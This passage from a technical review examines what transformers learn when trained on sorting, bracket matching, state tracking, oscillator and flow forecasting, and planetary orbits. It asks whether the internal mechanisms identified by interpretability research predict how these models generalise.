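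The reversal comes from the inputs on which each solution fails. Two-stage models make mistakes when many numbers lie close to the minimum, and this happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models cope better with such crowding but worse with some lists that contain duplicates. Suppose the smallest number has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next smallest has score $a_2$. The smallest number gets more attention than all the copies combined only if

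$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

With 15 copies, the lead must be at least 2.7. The researchers hypothesize that a second layer helps produce such large leads.

They also trained models to make change with the greedy method, which always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 15, the model should write the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0. After training on sets of eight coins, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets. But reliance varied more continuously than in sorting, and its link with generalisation was weaker.

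The number of layers a solution uses therefore doesn't predict how it will behave on longer inputs. Predicting that requires knowing which inputs it gets wrong and whether such cases are more common among longer inputs.

### Brackets: one condition, many attention patterns

Removing a layer revealed which algorithm the sorting models had learned. Attention patterns alone can be much less informative, as *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed for brackets of several types. In this task "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not, so to predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would keep the open brackets in a stack, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

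Wen and colleagues asked what a two-layer transformer must do to predict brackets correctly at any length. They assumed an idealised first layer that supplies only the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair has no bearing on what comes later, so its two contributions to the second layer's attention output should cancel. The proof inserts $\beta$ copies of one matched pair into a string. Let $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ be the contributions of the two brackets, and $v$ the contribution of everything else. After normalisation, the attention output is

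$$\frac{v + \beta\,(u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}})}{\left\lVert v + \beta\,(u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}})\right\rVert}.$$

If the pair does not cancel, its share grows with $\beta$ until $v$ has almost no effect. But $v$ encodes which bracket is still open, so the model must eventually make a mistake. Cancellation is therefore necessary, provided that every bracket contributes something. This means the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket the model attends from. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and constructed a transformer for which it is sufficient.

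Many attention patterns satisfy the condition. Uniform attention does, because it gives every bracket the same score, so all the differences are zero. After "[()", the two round brackets cancel in the average, leaving the square bracket and a starting token. Averaging over a longer string makes this remainder smaller, but normalisation restores its size, and the MLP can then identify which bracket to close. Uniform attention can therefore solve the task at any length, although a plot of the attention weights would show nothing about brackets.

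Trained models also vary widely in their attention patterns. The experiments used two bracket types, at most four levels of nesting and strings of length less than 28, and every model reached at least 97% accuracy on familiar inputs. On one nested string, the squared difference between two models' attention patterns averaged 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. Supplying an idealised first layer reduced the average difference to 0.24. As with the 270 bracket classifiers, high accuracy on familiar inputs did not guarantee high accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell well short of ideal on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and it was lower for models that violated the balance condition more.

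Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty based on the theory. They placed nested matched brackets in front of a string and penalised any change in the model's outputs for the string itself. In models with an idealised first layer, this reduced the violations and improved accuracy on the long strings. The result supports the balance account, but the penalty compares only outputs, so anyone who knew that matched brackets should not affect later ones could have designed it without looking inside a model.

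### Shortcuts in state tracking

Matching brackets is an example of state tracking, which means updating a record of a situation as events change it. A recurrent network does this naturally because it reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols in its input, so it cannot use a separate layer for each update.

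Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers simulate automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. A transformer can combine neighbouring state updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. Some automata allow a shortcut whose depth does not grow with sequence length. For example, a transformer can decide whether a sequence has an odd number of ones by using uniform attention to count them and an MLP to convert the count to odd or even.

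The researchers trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length. But performance on the odd-or-even task fell when the proportion of ones moved away from one half, and also when sequences were longer than those in training. The counting shortcut would explain both failures. If each symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one, only about one sequence in 25,000 contains 70 or more ones, so the MLP is rarely trained on high counts. A similar problem occurs in modular addition with numbers left out of training.

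Accuracy varied with the number of ones, as this explanation predicts, although Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple models in detail. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in the same tests. Transformers matched it when they output each intermediate state and their attention favoured recent tokens. These two changes removed the shortcut, but also the speed advantage of processing all the symbols at once.

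Remembering a single bit was also hard to learn reliably. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gave models sequences of instructions to write a bit, ignore one, or read back the last bit written. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% were "write", so the last write was usually about 10 instructions back. One test raised the share of "ignore" to 98%, putting the last write roughly 100 instructions back. Another lowered the "ignore" share to 10%, which made writes frequent.

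Transformers that seemed perfect on familiar sequences made scattered mistakes on both tests, and their error rates varied between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no mistakes in any of 100 runs. Diluted attention could explain the transformers' errors over long distances, but not their errors on sequences with frequent writes. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect several causes, including attention that puts most of its weight on the wrong write.

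The researchers tried to repair the fault by adding a training penalty that made attention sharper. Errors fell by about a factor of ten but did not disappear, and some models with sharp attention put all of it on the wrong position. Across 10,625 transformers, the best remedy by a wide margin was to train on the rare kinds of sequence as well. With that data, 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors. The diagnosis of diluted attention led to a partial improvement, but the best remedy did not depend on it.

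### Two mechanisms for tracking rearrangements

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives more detailed evidence about the mechanisms. They trained language models, mostly a pretrained one with 160 million parameters, to track three or five objects through 100 successive rearrangements. Activation patching and probes pointed to two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, each layer combines longer blocks of rearrangements than the one before, much like the pairing described above. The parity-associative mechanism first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which for three objects narrows the six possible orders to three. It then uses a similar block-by-block procedure to find the correct order among those that remain.

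Patching can distinguish parity-associative models from associative ones. Li, Guo and Andreas ran a model on a sequence with its first rearrangement changed, then restored the original activations for the earlier part of the sequence at one layer. In a parity-associative model, restoring these activations at a middle layer could recover most of the information about the final order but leave its parity wrong. Associative models showed no such separation. The researchers describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm.

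Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different mechanisms, either associative or parity-associative. Both kinds were accurate up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models, which still got the parity right when they began to get the order wrong.

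Earlier training could change which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm, and models trained from scratch that first learned to predict sequences with a simple topic structure then learned the associative one. However, Li, Guo and Andreas classified these models by their accuracy on sequences of different lengths early in training and did not repeat the full patching and probing analysis, so the results are stronger evidence about the models' behaviour than about their mechanism.

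*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) examines how such failures depend on the kind of update. It tests four levels, which are setting a variable once, overwriting it, changing it by an amount (as in $x = x + 5$), and swapping it with another variable. Models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences, and they did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, generalised perfectly on the first three levels but only partly on swaps. The frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, handled the two easiest levels well, but their accuracy on the harder two fell to chance when inputs reached tens of thousands of tokens.

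On the new benchmark, transformers without positional encodings began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while those with rotary encodings, which represent position by rotating queries and keys, did not begin to fail until roughly ten times that length. This contrasts with the sorting work, where Gatmiry and colleagues left out positional encodings because they considered this necessary for handling longer lists. The tasks may explain the difference, since input order does not change a sorted list, but the value of a variable depends on which assignment came last.

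## What attention computes when trained on oscillators and flows

A model that forecasts readings from a sensor on a vibrating beam or in a river works with numbers rather than the symbols used in sorting and bracket matching. It predicts the next measurement from a window of past ones. Researchers often know the exact laws behind these measurements, so they can work out what a correct forecasting rule requires and then check whether attention can provide it.

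### Forecasting from past values

An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. For a mass on a frictionless spring, two earlier values are enough. If $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the swing and $\Delta t$ the time between measurements, a trigonometric identity gives

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega\,\Delta t)\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

With $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.5$, the first coefficient is 1.755. A mass released from position 1 is at 0.8776 one step later, and the rule gives 1.755 × 0.8776 − 1 = 0.540 for the next step. The subtraction is essential because the mass's direction and speed can be worked out only from the difference between two positions.

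Attention also computes a weighted sum over past time steps. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares attention weights to the coefficients of an autoregression, except that a transformer recomputes them for each new window.

Past values can also make up for unmeasured quantities. For example, two photographs of a pendulum taken in quick succession show which way it is swinging, which a single photograph cannot. Delay embedding extends this idea by using successive measurements of one quantity in place of the system's full state. By Takens' theorem (1981), if the system's long-term motion stays on a set of dimension $d$ (its attractor), then $2d+1$ successive measurements, or five for a two-dimensional attractor, are generally enough to identify the state.

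### Why one head cannot follow a smooth oscillation

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, asked which autoregressive rules attention can reproduce. They reduced a transformer to one layer with a single attention head, removing the MLP and the residual path. From two past values, such a model predicts

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = w\,(\alpha_1 x_t + \alpha_2 x_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_1, \alpha_2 > 0, \quad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1,$$

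where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the attention weights and $w$ is a learned output weight. Since softmax weights are positive and add to one, the expression in brackets is an average (a "convex combination") and lies between the two measurements. No average of 1 and 0.878 can reach 0.540.

The output weight can rescale the average, and a suitable $w$ would turn 0.939 into 0.540. But $w$ has the same sign for every input, and later in the same swing the positions 0.540 and 0.071 come just before −0.416. When both positions are positive, the forecast has the same sign as $w$, so no value of $w$ is right at both moments. The two effective coefficients, $w\alpha_1$ and $w\alpha_2$, must share a sign, whereas predicting the spring's motion requires 1.755 and −1. Learned position encodings add an offset to the forecast, but the coefficients still share a sign.

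Duthé and colleagues tested this on a lightly damped spring measured 25 times a second. With a stiff spring, the correct coefficients are about −0.44 and −0.98. Both are negative, so a negative output weight can supply them, and the trained model reproduced the motion and its frequency of 7.12 Hz. With a spring a quarter as stiff, the first coefficient is positive and the second negative. The model's forecasts still oscillated visibly, but their spectrum had no distinct peak at the true frequency of 3.56 Hz.

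In the formula, the measuring rate matters as much as the spring. The first coefficient, $2\cos(\omega\,\Delta t)$, is negative only when there are fewer than four measurements per cycle. The stiff spring had 3.5 and the softer one had 7. If the stiff spring were measured twice as often, the single head would therefore be unable to compute its motion, even though the data would trace that motion in more detail.

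*Beyond Similarity* (2026) proves a more general version of the limit. If a rule needs weights that are negative or do not add to one, a single softmax head cannot follow it on every input, whatever its query and key matrices. The proof shrinks all the inputs towards zero. Attention scores are products of two inputs, so they shrink faster than the inputs, and the head approaches a plain average. Without position encodings, the same step would also rule out fixed weights that are positive but unequal.

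Ordinary transformers have several ways around the limit. The residual path is the simplest, because it adds the latest measurement to the output separately. For the spring with $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.5$, uniform attention is then enough, since

$$2.755\,x_t - 2 \times \frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} = 1.755\,x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

A second head also works, because the output layer can subtract one head's average from the other's. Duthé and colleagues trained a two-head version on the softer spring, again without a residual path, and it reproduced the motion. Its output weights were 1.087 and −1.244, which have opposite signs, as the explanation predicts. But the model cannot have learned the spring's exact rule. Each head's attention weights add to one, so by the paper's formula the coefficients on the two past values must add to −0.157, while the spring's add to about 0.26. The model presumably compensates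 with position offsets and with attention weights that vary from step to step.

An MLP can also help, but it may lack the information it needs if it receives only a blend of past values, so it is most useful with a residual path. Duthé and colleagues say that the limit applies to their simplified model, not to practical transformers.

### Recovering what nobody measured

Two masses joined by springs vibrate at two frequencies at once, and a linear forecasting rule needs two past values for each frequency, or four in total. When Duthé and colleagues gave the model the positions of both masses, three time steps were enough for it to recover both frequencies. When they gave it the position of only one mass, it failed with three steps and succeeded with four, which is consistent with the linear rule's requirement.

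In nonlinear systems, the next state is no longer a weighted sum of past states. The models for these systems include the MLP and residual path again. Attention gathers information about the current state, and the MLP computes the next one. In the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example, friction depends on position, so small swings grow, large ones shrink, and the motion settles into a repeating loop. When the models received both position and velocity, attention made little difference, and an MLP given only the current state had an error of about $10^{-7}$.

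With the velocity hidden, the results were very different.

| Model | Positions received | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MLP alone | 1 | 0.025 |
| Polynomial autoregression | 5 | 0.0022 |
| Attention and MLP, no position encodings | 5 | 0.0018 |
| Attention and MLP, with position encodings | 5 | 0.00002 |

The oscillator passes through most positions twice per cycle, once in each direction, so an MLP that receives only the position cannot determine the direction. In the transformers, attention added a different correction for each direction. Without position encodings, the head gave the five positions almost equal weight. The resulting average still helps indicate direction, because a mass above its recent average is probably rising.

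These results show more clearly that a history helps than that attention does. The transformers received five positions and the MLP only one, and the table has no MLP that received all five. The polynomial model, given the same five positions, did about as well as attention without position encodings but about a hundred times worse than the best transformer. Attention may therefore add something beyond access to the past, but a third-degree polynomial is a limited baseline.

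A long enough history does not help if the network has too few dimensions to represent it. Duthé and colleagues showed this with the Chafee–Infante equation, which describes a quantity that spreads along a line while also growing and saturating. Its long-term behaviour has two dimensions, and the models received five successive values from a single point on the line. Models with two latent dimensions (two numbers per position in the residual stream) gave erratic results over ten seeds, and some were worse than an MLP with no history. Models with three were the most accurate. Inside a three-dimensional model, the states lay on a two-dimensional surface, so the extra dimension was not needed to hold more information about the system. The researchers suggest that the network needs it to spread the states out without overlaps before the MLP reduces them again, and that the equation's symmetry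 may make overlaps more likely.

Their last system is water or air flowing past a cylinder, and here they also tested the models at unseen parameters. The flow sheds a regular train of vortices whose pattern depends on the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity. The models received five to seven successive velocities from one point in the flow. They trained on Reynolds numbers from 125 to 725, and the test set included 100, 733 and 750. Errors were lowest in the middle of the range and grew towards both ends, and the models were clearly less accurate at the unseen values.

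The errors may stem from the latent space, where each Reynolds number produces a loop of states. In this model the loops overlapped, so one point could represent different flows. When the researchers gave a second model the Reynolds number as an extra input, the loops separated and the errors became smaller and more even. They also reconstructed the whole velocity field from the latent state, and the error was about 70 times smaller with the second model. Much of this difference would not have appeared in one-step forecasts alone. The same problem arises with small transformers trained on planetary orbits.

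The improvement at unseen Reynolds numbers is modest evidence that interpretability improves robustness. All three unseen values lie close to the training range. Supplying the Reynolds number also gives the model new information, and an engineer could have thought to do this without examining the latent space.

### Which numerical method a transformer uses

These experiments show what attention must achieve, but not which calculation a full transformer performs. In *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied this calculation for a spring whose position $x$ and velocity $v$ are both given. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and one head per layer. Each training series had its own frequency and time step, so a model had to infer the right update from the earlier points in the series.

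The researchers considered three methods that a programmer might use. A linear multistep method combines positions, velocities and accelerations from several past steps. A Taylor expansion extrapolates from the latest step using successive rates of change. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a matrix that gives the next state exactly. For an undamped spring this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ v_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

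The first two methods are accurate only for short steps, but the training steps lasted up to a full cycle. For a mass released at position 1 with $\omega\,\Delta t = 3$, a third-order Taylor expansion gives a position of −3.5, while the true position is −0.99.

Each method relies on an intermediate quantity that appears in neither the input nor the output. For the matrix exponential method, this is the matrix itself. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed that a model which uses a method should meet four criteria:

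1. A probe can read the intermediate from the model's activations.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better also forecast better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some layer's activations. The researchers check this with a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate.
4. Replacing the activations with those predicted from the intermediate preserves the forecasts, and changing the intermediate changes them as expected.

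The matrix exponential came out ahead on all four. The first and third rows give the highest score that any model reached.

| Evidence, undamped spring | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variance of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
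| Share of models that passed the replacement test | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The replacement test is the strongest of these, but to pass it, a model only had to forecast better after the replacement than a constant guess at the average. The other two methods passed in 44% of models, although the researchers doubt that any model uses them. They point out that the three intermediates are mathematically related, so activations built only from the matrix exponential give the other two methods similar scores on the first and third criteria. The result favours the matrix exponential over the other two methods but doesn't rule out methods that weren't tested.

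The criteria can also fail to detect a method that a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues first tried them on a simpler task, where the model infers a number $w$ from examples of $y = wx$ and applies it to a new $x$. Setting $w$ to a chosen value inside the network worked fully in only 4 of 25 models. A model can solve the task without representing $w$, by multiplying the $y$ from an earlier example by the ratio of the new $x$ to that example's $x$.

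The models forecast well at frequencies above and below the training range. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports training frequencies from $\pi/4$ to $5\pi/4$ and test frequencies from 0 to $\pi/4$ and from $5\pi/4$ to $3\pi/2$. The time step in the training data scales with the length of the cycle. If the test data followed the same rule, the angles $\omega\,\Delta t$ were all familiar and only the relation between position and velocity was new, so the test was easier than the frequencies suggest.

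More impressively, models trained only on springs that oscillate as they come to rest could also forecast springs with so much friction that they return without oscillating. The formulas for the two kinds of motion look different, but the underlying law has the same form, and the researchers infer that the models use a numerical method that suits both. Yet the evidence for any particular method is weakest here, where the success on unfamiliar inputs is most surprising. With friction, the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in a layer's activations, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest several reasons: the models may use an unlisted method, the motion dies away and so needs less precision, and the matrices contain more numbers to encode.

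### Forecasting a system absent from training

A harder test is to change the law of motion between training and testing. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on a single variable from one system, then used it to continue a series from a different system. The network turns each measurement into one of 100 tokens and takes up to 512 tokens as context. Over 100 pairs of systems, its forecasts of the unseen system beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

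Bao and colleagues propose that the network learns the new system's behaviour from the context by approximating the system's transfer operator. One can approximate this operator by dividing the possible states into cells and recording how often the system moves from each cell to every other cell in one step. The resulting table of frequencies can be used to forecast the system without knowing its equations. The network receives only one variable, so it has to use short runs of recent values as the states, as in delay embedding.

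Several observations fit this account. The researchers took networks trained only on three-variable systems and tested them on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere that can have any number of variables. As the attractor's dimension grew, the simple statistical model that best matched each network's forecasts used proportionally more past values. The attention weights also became more varied by one measure, even though a single series doesn't directly show how many variables produced it. The slowest patterns in a transition table built from a network's forecasts matched those of the real system, including the regions where a trajectory lingers.

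The effect of context length fits too. Suppose the current state has appeared $N$ times in the context and $M$ different states can follow it. Estimating their probabilities by counting leads to an expected error of about

$$\frac{M-1}{2N},$$

measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gap between two probability distributions. Twenty occurrences and five possible successors give 0.1, and doubling the context halves that. The error in the long-run distribution of the networks' forecasts fell with context length at about this rate.

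Earlier work had shown that two-layer transformers can count transitions in this way. But almost all the evidence from Bao and colleagues comes from comparing a network's forecasts with those that counting would produce. They did not remove or patch a counting circuit to see whether the forecasts depended on it, so their account is better supported as a description of the networks' behaviour than as an explanation of the mechanism behind it.

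The networks also retain much that is specific to the training system. Bao and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the training system and the unseen system in each pair, then measured the KL divergence between the two models. The larger the divergence, the worse the transformer did on the unseen system (rank correlation 0.72 over 500 pairs). The divergence can be used to warn of failure, and calculating it requires only the data, not the network's internals.

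During training, the error on new trajectories from the training system fell, rose as the network overfitted, and then fell below its previous minimum, a pattern known as double descent. The error on the unfamiliar system also went through double descent, but earlier in training. As a result, there was an early period when further training improved forecasts of the familiar system and worsened those of the unfamiliar one. Deciding when to stop training from the familiar system's error alone could therefore miss a better stopping point for transfer. Bao and colleagues did not develop a stopping rule from this result. Such a rule would require test data from other systems, but no knowledge of the network's mechanism.

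### Whether any of this improved a forecaster

Adding a second attention head is the clearest repair, since the sign analysis explains why one head fails and why two can succeed. However, the second head restored something the experimenters had removed, and they tested it on the spring problem it was meant to fix. Other researchers have changed attention itself to allow negative weights. *Signed Dual Attention* (2026) proposes a mechanism that uses strong negative relations between measurements as well as strong positive ones. In *XCTFormer* (2026), a forecaster with signed weights performed about 1.3% better than the same model with its negative weights set to zero. The gain may be small because the rest of the network can already subtract.

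A larger gain on unfamiliar systems came from theory. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, began with dynamic mode decomposition, an established technique that finds the matrix that best maps each state in a series to the next. They showed that attention without softmax, applied repeatedly, solves the same problem by gradient descent. Each pass updates the forecasts $Z$ by

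$$Z \leftarrow Z + \eta\, X X_-^{\top}\left(X_+ - Z_-\right).$$

Here $X$ holds the states in the context, $X_-$ all of them except the last, $X_+$ all except the first, and $Z_-$ the current forecasts of $X_+$. The bracketed term is the remaining error, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The product $XX_-^{\top}$ measures the similarity between states, as attention scores do, but its entries can be negative, so the limit on signs does not apply.

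Lai and colleagues built small models that repeat such a step many times. They trained the models to predict one time step ahead on easier versions of a system, then tested them on long forecasts of harder versions. One system was the Duffing oscillator, which can move chaotically between two regions. At a parameter setting not seen in training, the forecasts stayed in one region when the model used one pass, but covered the whole chaotic attractor when it used 32. A related 17-parameter model forecast how a substance drifts and spreads in a flow. It recovered the correct ratio of drift to spreading from the context, even at values outside the training range.

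This is the only work in the group in which an account of what attention computes led to a design that then did well on clearly harder systems. But the account came from the mathematics of attention and forecasting, not from examining the inside of a trained network. Much of the 17-parameter model's success may also be due to the fitting procedure, which came close to the limit of numerical precision both from a starting point learned in training and from the simple assumption that nothing changes.

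## Accurate orbit forecasts with and without the law of gravitation

Astronomers can predict where a planet will go next in two classic ways. One is to fit an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the shape Johannes Kepler described, and continue along it. The other is to calculate the path from Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, under which the sun pulls the planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The two methods agree almost perfectly for an ordinary planet, but Newton's also covers a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, whose path is not an ellipse. A network that forecasts orbits accurately might use either method or neither, and ordinary tests would not reveal which.

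In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model receives the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals and predicts their next positions. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, which serve as tokens. On new solar systems, the predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

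### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model generalises from a few examples of a new task. They call this test an inductive-bias probe, although it involves fine-tuning the whole model rather than examining its activations.

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model. For orbits, its state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
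2. They invent 100 small tasks. In each, the correct output is a random linear function of the state, and 100 examples come with answers.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs and measure how far each copy's answers to two inputs differ.
5. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

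If $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the similarity of its answers to inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, averaged over the datasets, is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right].$$

The probe tests whether the copies give similar answers to two inputs when their states are similar. The measured difference between two inputs is zero if every copy gives them the same answer. The probe doesn't score accuracy, because 100 examples are compatible with many functions of the state. The orbit model did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

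The same study also applied the probe to a simpler case, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Two sequences of moves that end at the same position should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM 0.78, although both always predicted legal moves. In the board game Othello, the fine-tuned models tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same next moves. Training to predict the next token may therefore preserve only as much of the state as that prediction requires. The Othello models that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board.

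### A force law that changes with the data

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict gravitational force. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so no model could work out that mass, which affects the force, from the trajectory alone. The researchers therefore included two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

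They next used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to express the predicted forces in terms of the two masses and the distance. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which omits the distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law in every sample.

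To check whether the planets' low masses explained the result, Vafa and colleagues trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$. As the distance grows from 1 to 10, Newton's force falls by a factor of 100, while this one falls by a factor of about 8,000.

The five formulas don't show that the network contains five laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula and one irregular rule could produce different formulas in different samples. The evidence is stronger that the network fails to generalise according to Newton's law, since the probe and the force predictions both support this. Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data with a neural network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

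### Three causes and three fixes

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the released orbit model and trained simpler ones to find out why the law was missing. They identified three causes and proposed a fix for each.

The first cause is that the model receives coordinates as bins, each a token with its own entry in a lookup table. As in modular addition, the entries start out random, so before training two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trained embeddings and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, which would be hard to calculate from such a rough representation of position.

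In a smaller experiment with sine waves, the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this formula, twice as many bins need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins therefore helps, and using continuous coordinates removes the problem altogether. However, the rough map cannot be the whole explanation, because the original model forecast positions very accurately with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

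The second problem with continuous coordinates is that small errors accumulate when a model feeds its predictions back in as inputs. In one test, the model received 50 points and generated the next 50, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target, taught the model to recover from imperfect inputs. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous models beat binned ones at every amount of data. Without noise, continuous models could lose when data was plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

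The third cause is long context. Newton's law links acceleration to position, so over short steps two positions are enough to calculate the next:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,\vec r_t.$$

Here $M$ is the star's mass and $G$ is the gravitational constant. Liu and colleagues set $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The formula predicts that its next position will be (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). The earlier position has a negative weight, as it does for the spring, so a single attention head would need the rest of the network to compute the formula. A model with 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve.

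### Keplerian and Newtonian models

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for two sets of quantities to see which method their models had learned. The first set was the strength and components of the force. The second was half the ellipse's length, half its width, and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The scores are approximate and come from whichever layer scored best.

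| Probe accuracy ($R^2$) | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The researchers call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. A score of 0.9 is still high, so each model contains much of the information associated with the other method. However, the unexplained variance differs by a factor of 50 to 100.

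The Keplerian model made more accurate forecasts. When the models generated long stretches of orbit, errors were lower with longer contexts, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. The change that made the force readable therefore reduced accuracy on familiar orbits.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better on inputs far outside the training data, because its rule does not depend on the planet's history. They did not test this, and the model's design gives some reason to doubt it. Every training orbit had the same star. If the star were twice as heavy, a planet with the same two positions as in the example above would move to about (0.940, 0.199). The two-position model would still forecast roughly (0.980, 0.199), because its input would be identical. The star's mass could be inferred from a third position,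 but the model's context holds only two.

The same argument applies to a changed force law. A Newtonian model of this kind has learned one law with one constant, so it cannot detect a change in either. Its advantage should appear when the law stays the same but the planet's history becomes misleading or unhelpful. For instance, if a passing body suddenly pushed the planet, two positions after the push would be enough to calculate the force, while most of a long context would still describe the old ellipse. A comet that never returns would also be a good test.

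### Other masses and more planets

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran related tests in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, training transformers much like the original one on 100,000 single-planet systems. The models received 32 positions and generated the next 128. None of the models had a short context, and no test changed the force law, so the experiments cannot settle whether the Newtonian model has an advantage. They do show how forecasts respond to other masses and to extra planets, and whether teaching a model some physics makes it more robust.

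During training, some models had an extra output that predicted a physical quantity such as angular momentum, which depends on a planet's mass, distance from the star and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. Predicting angular momentum cut the mean squared error, averaged over three seeds, from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU. This average exaggerates the gain because one of the three models without the extra output did far worse than the other two. In a larger comparison with five seeds, the median error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. In two of those five seeds, predicting a quantity that is not conserved gave a lower error than predicting angular momentum.

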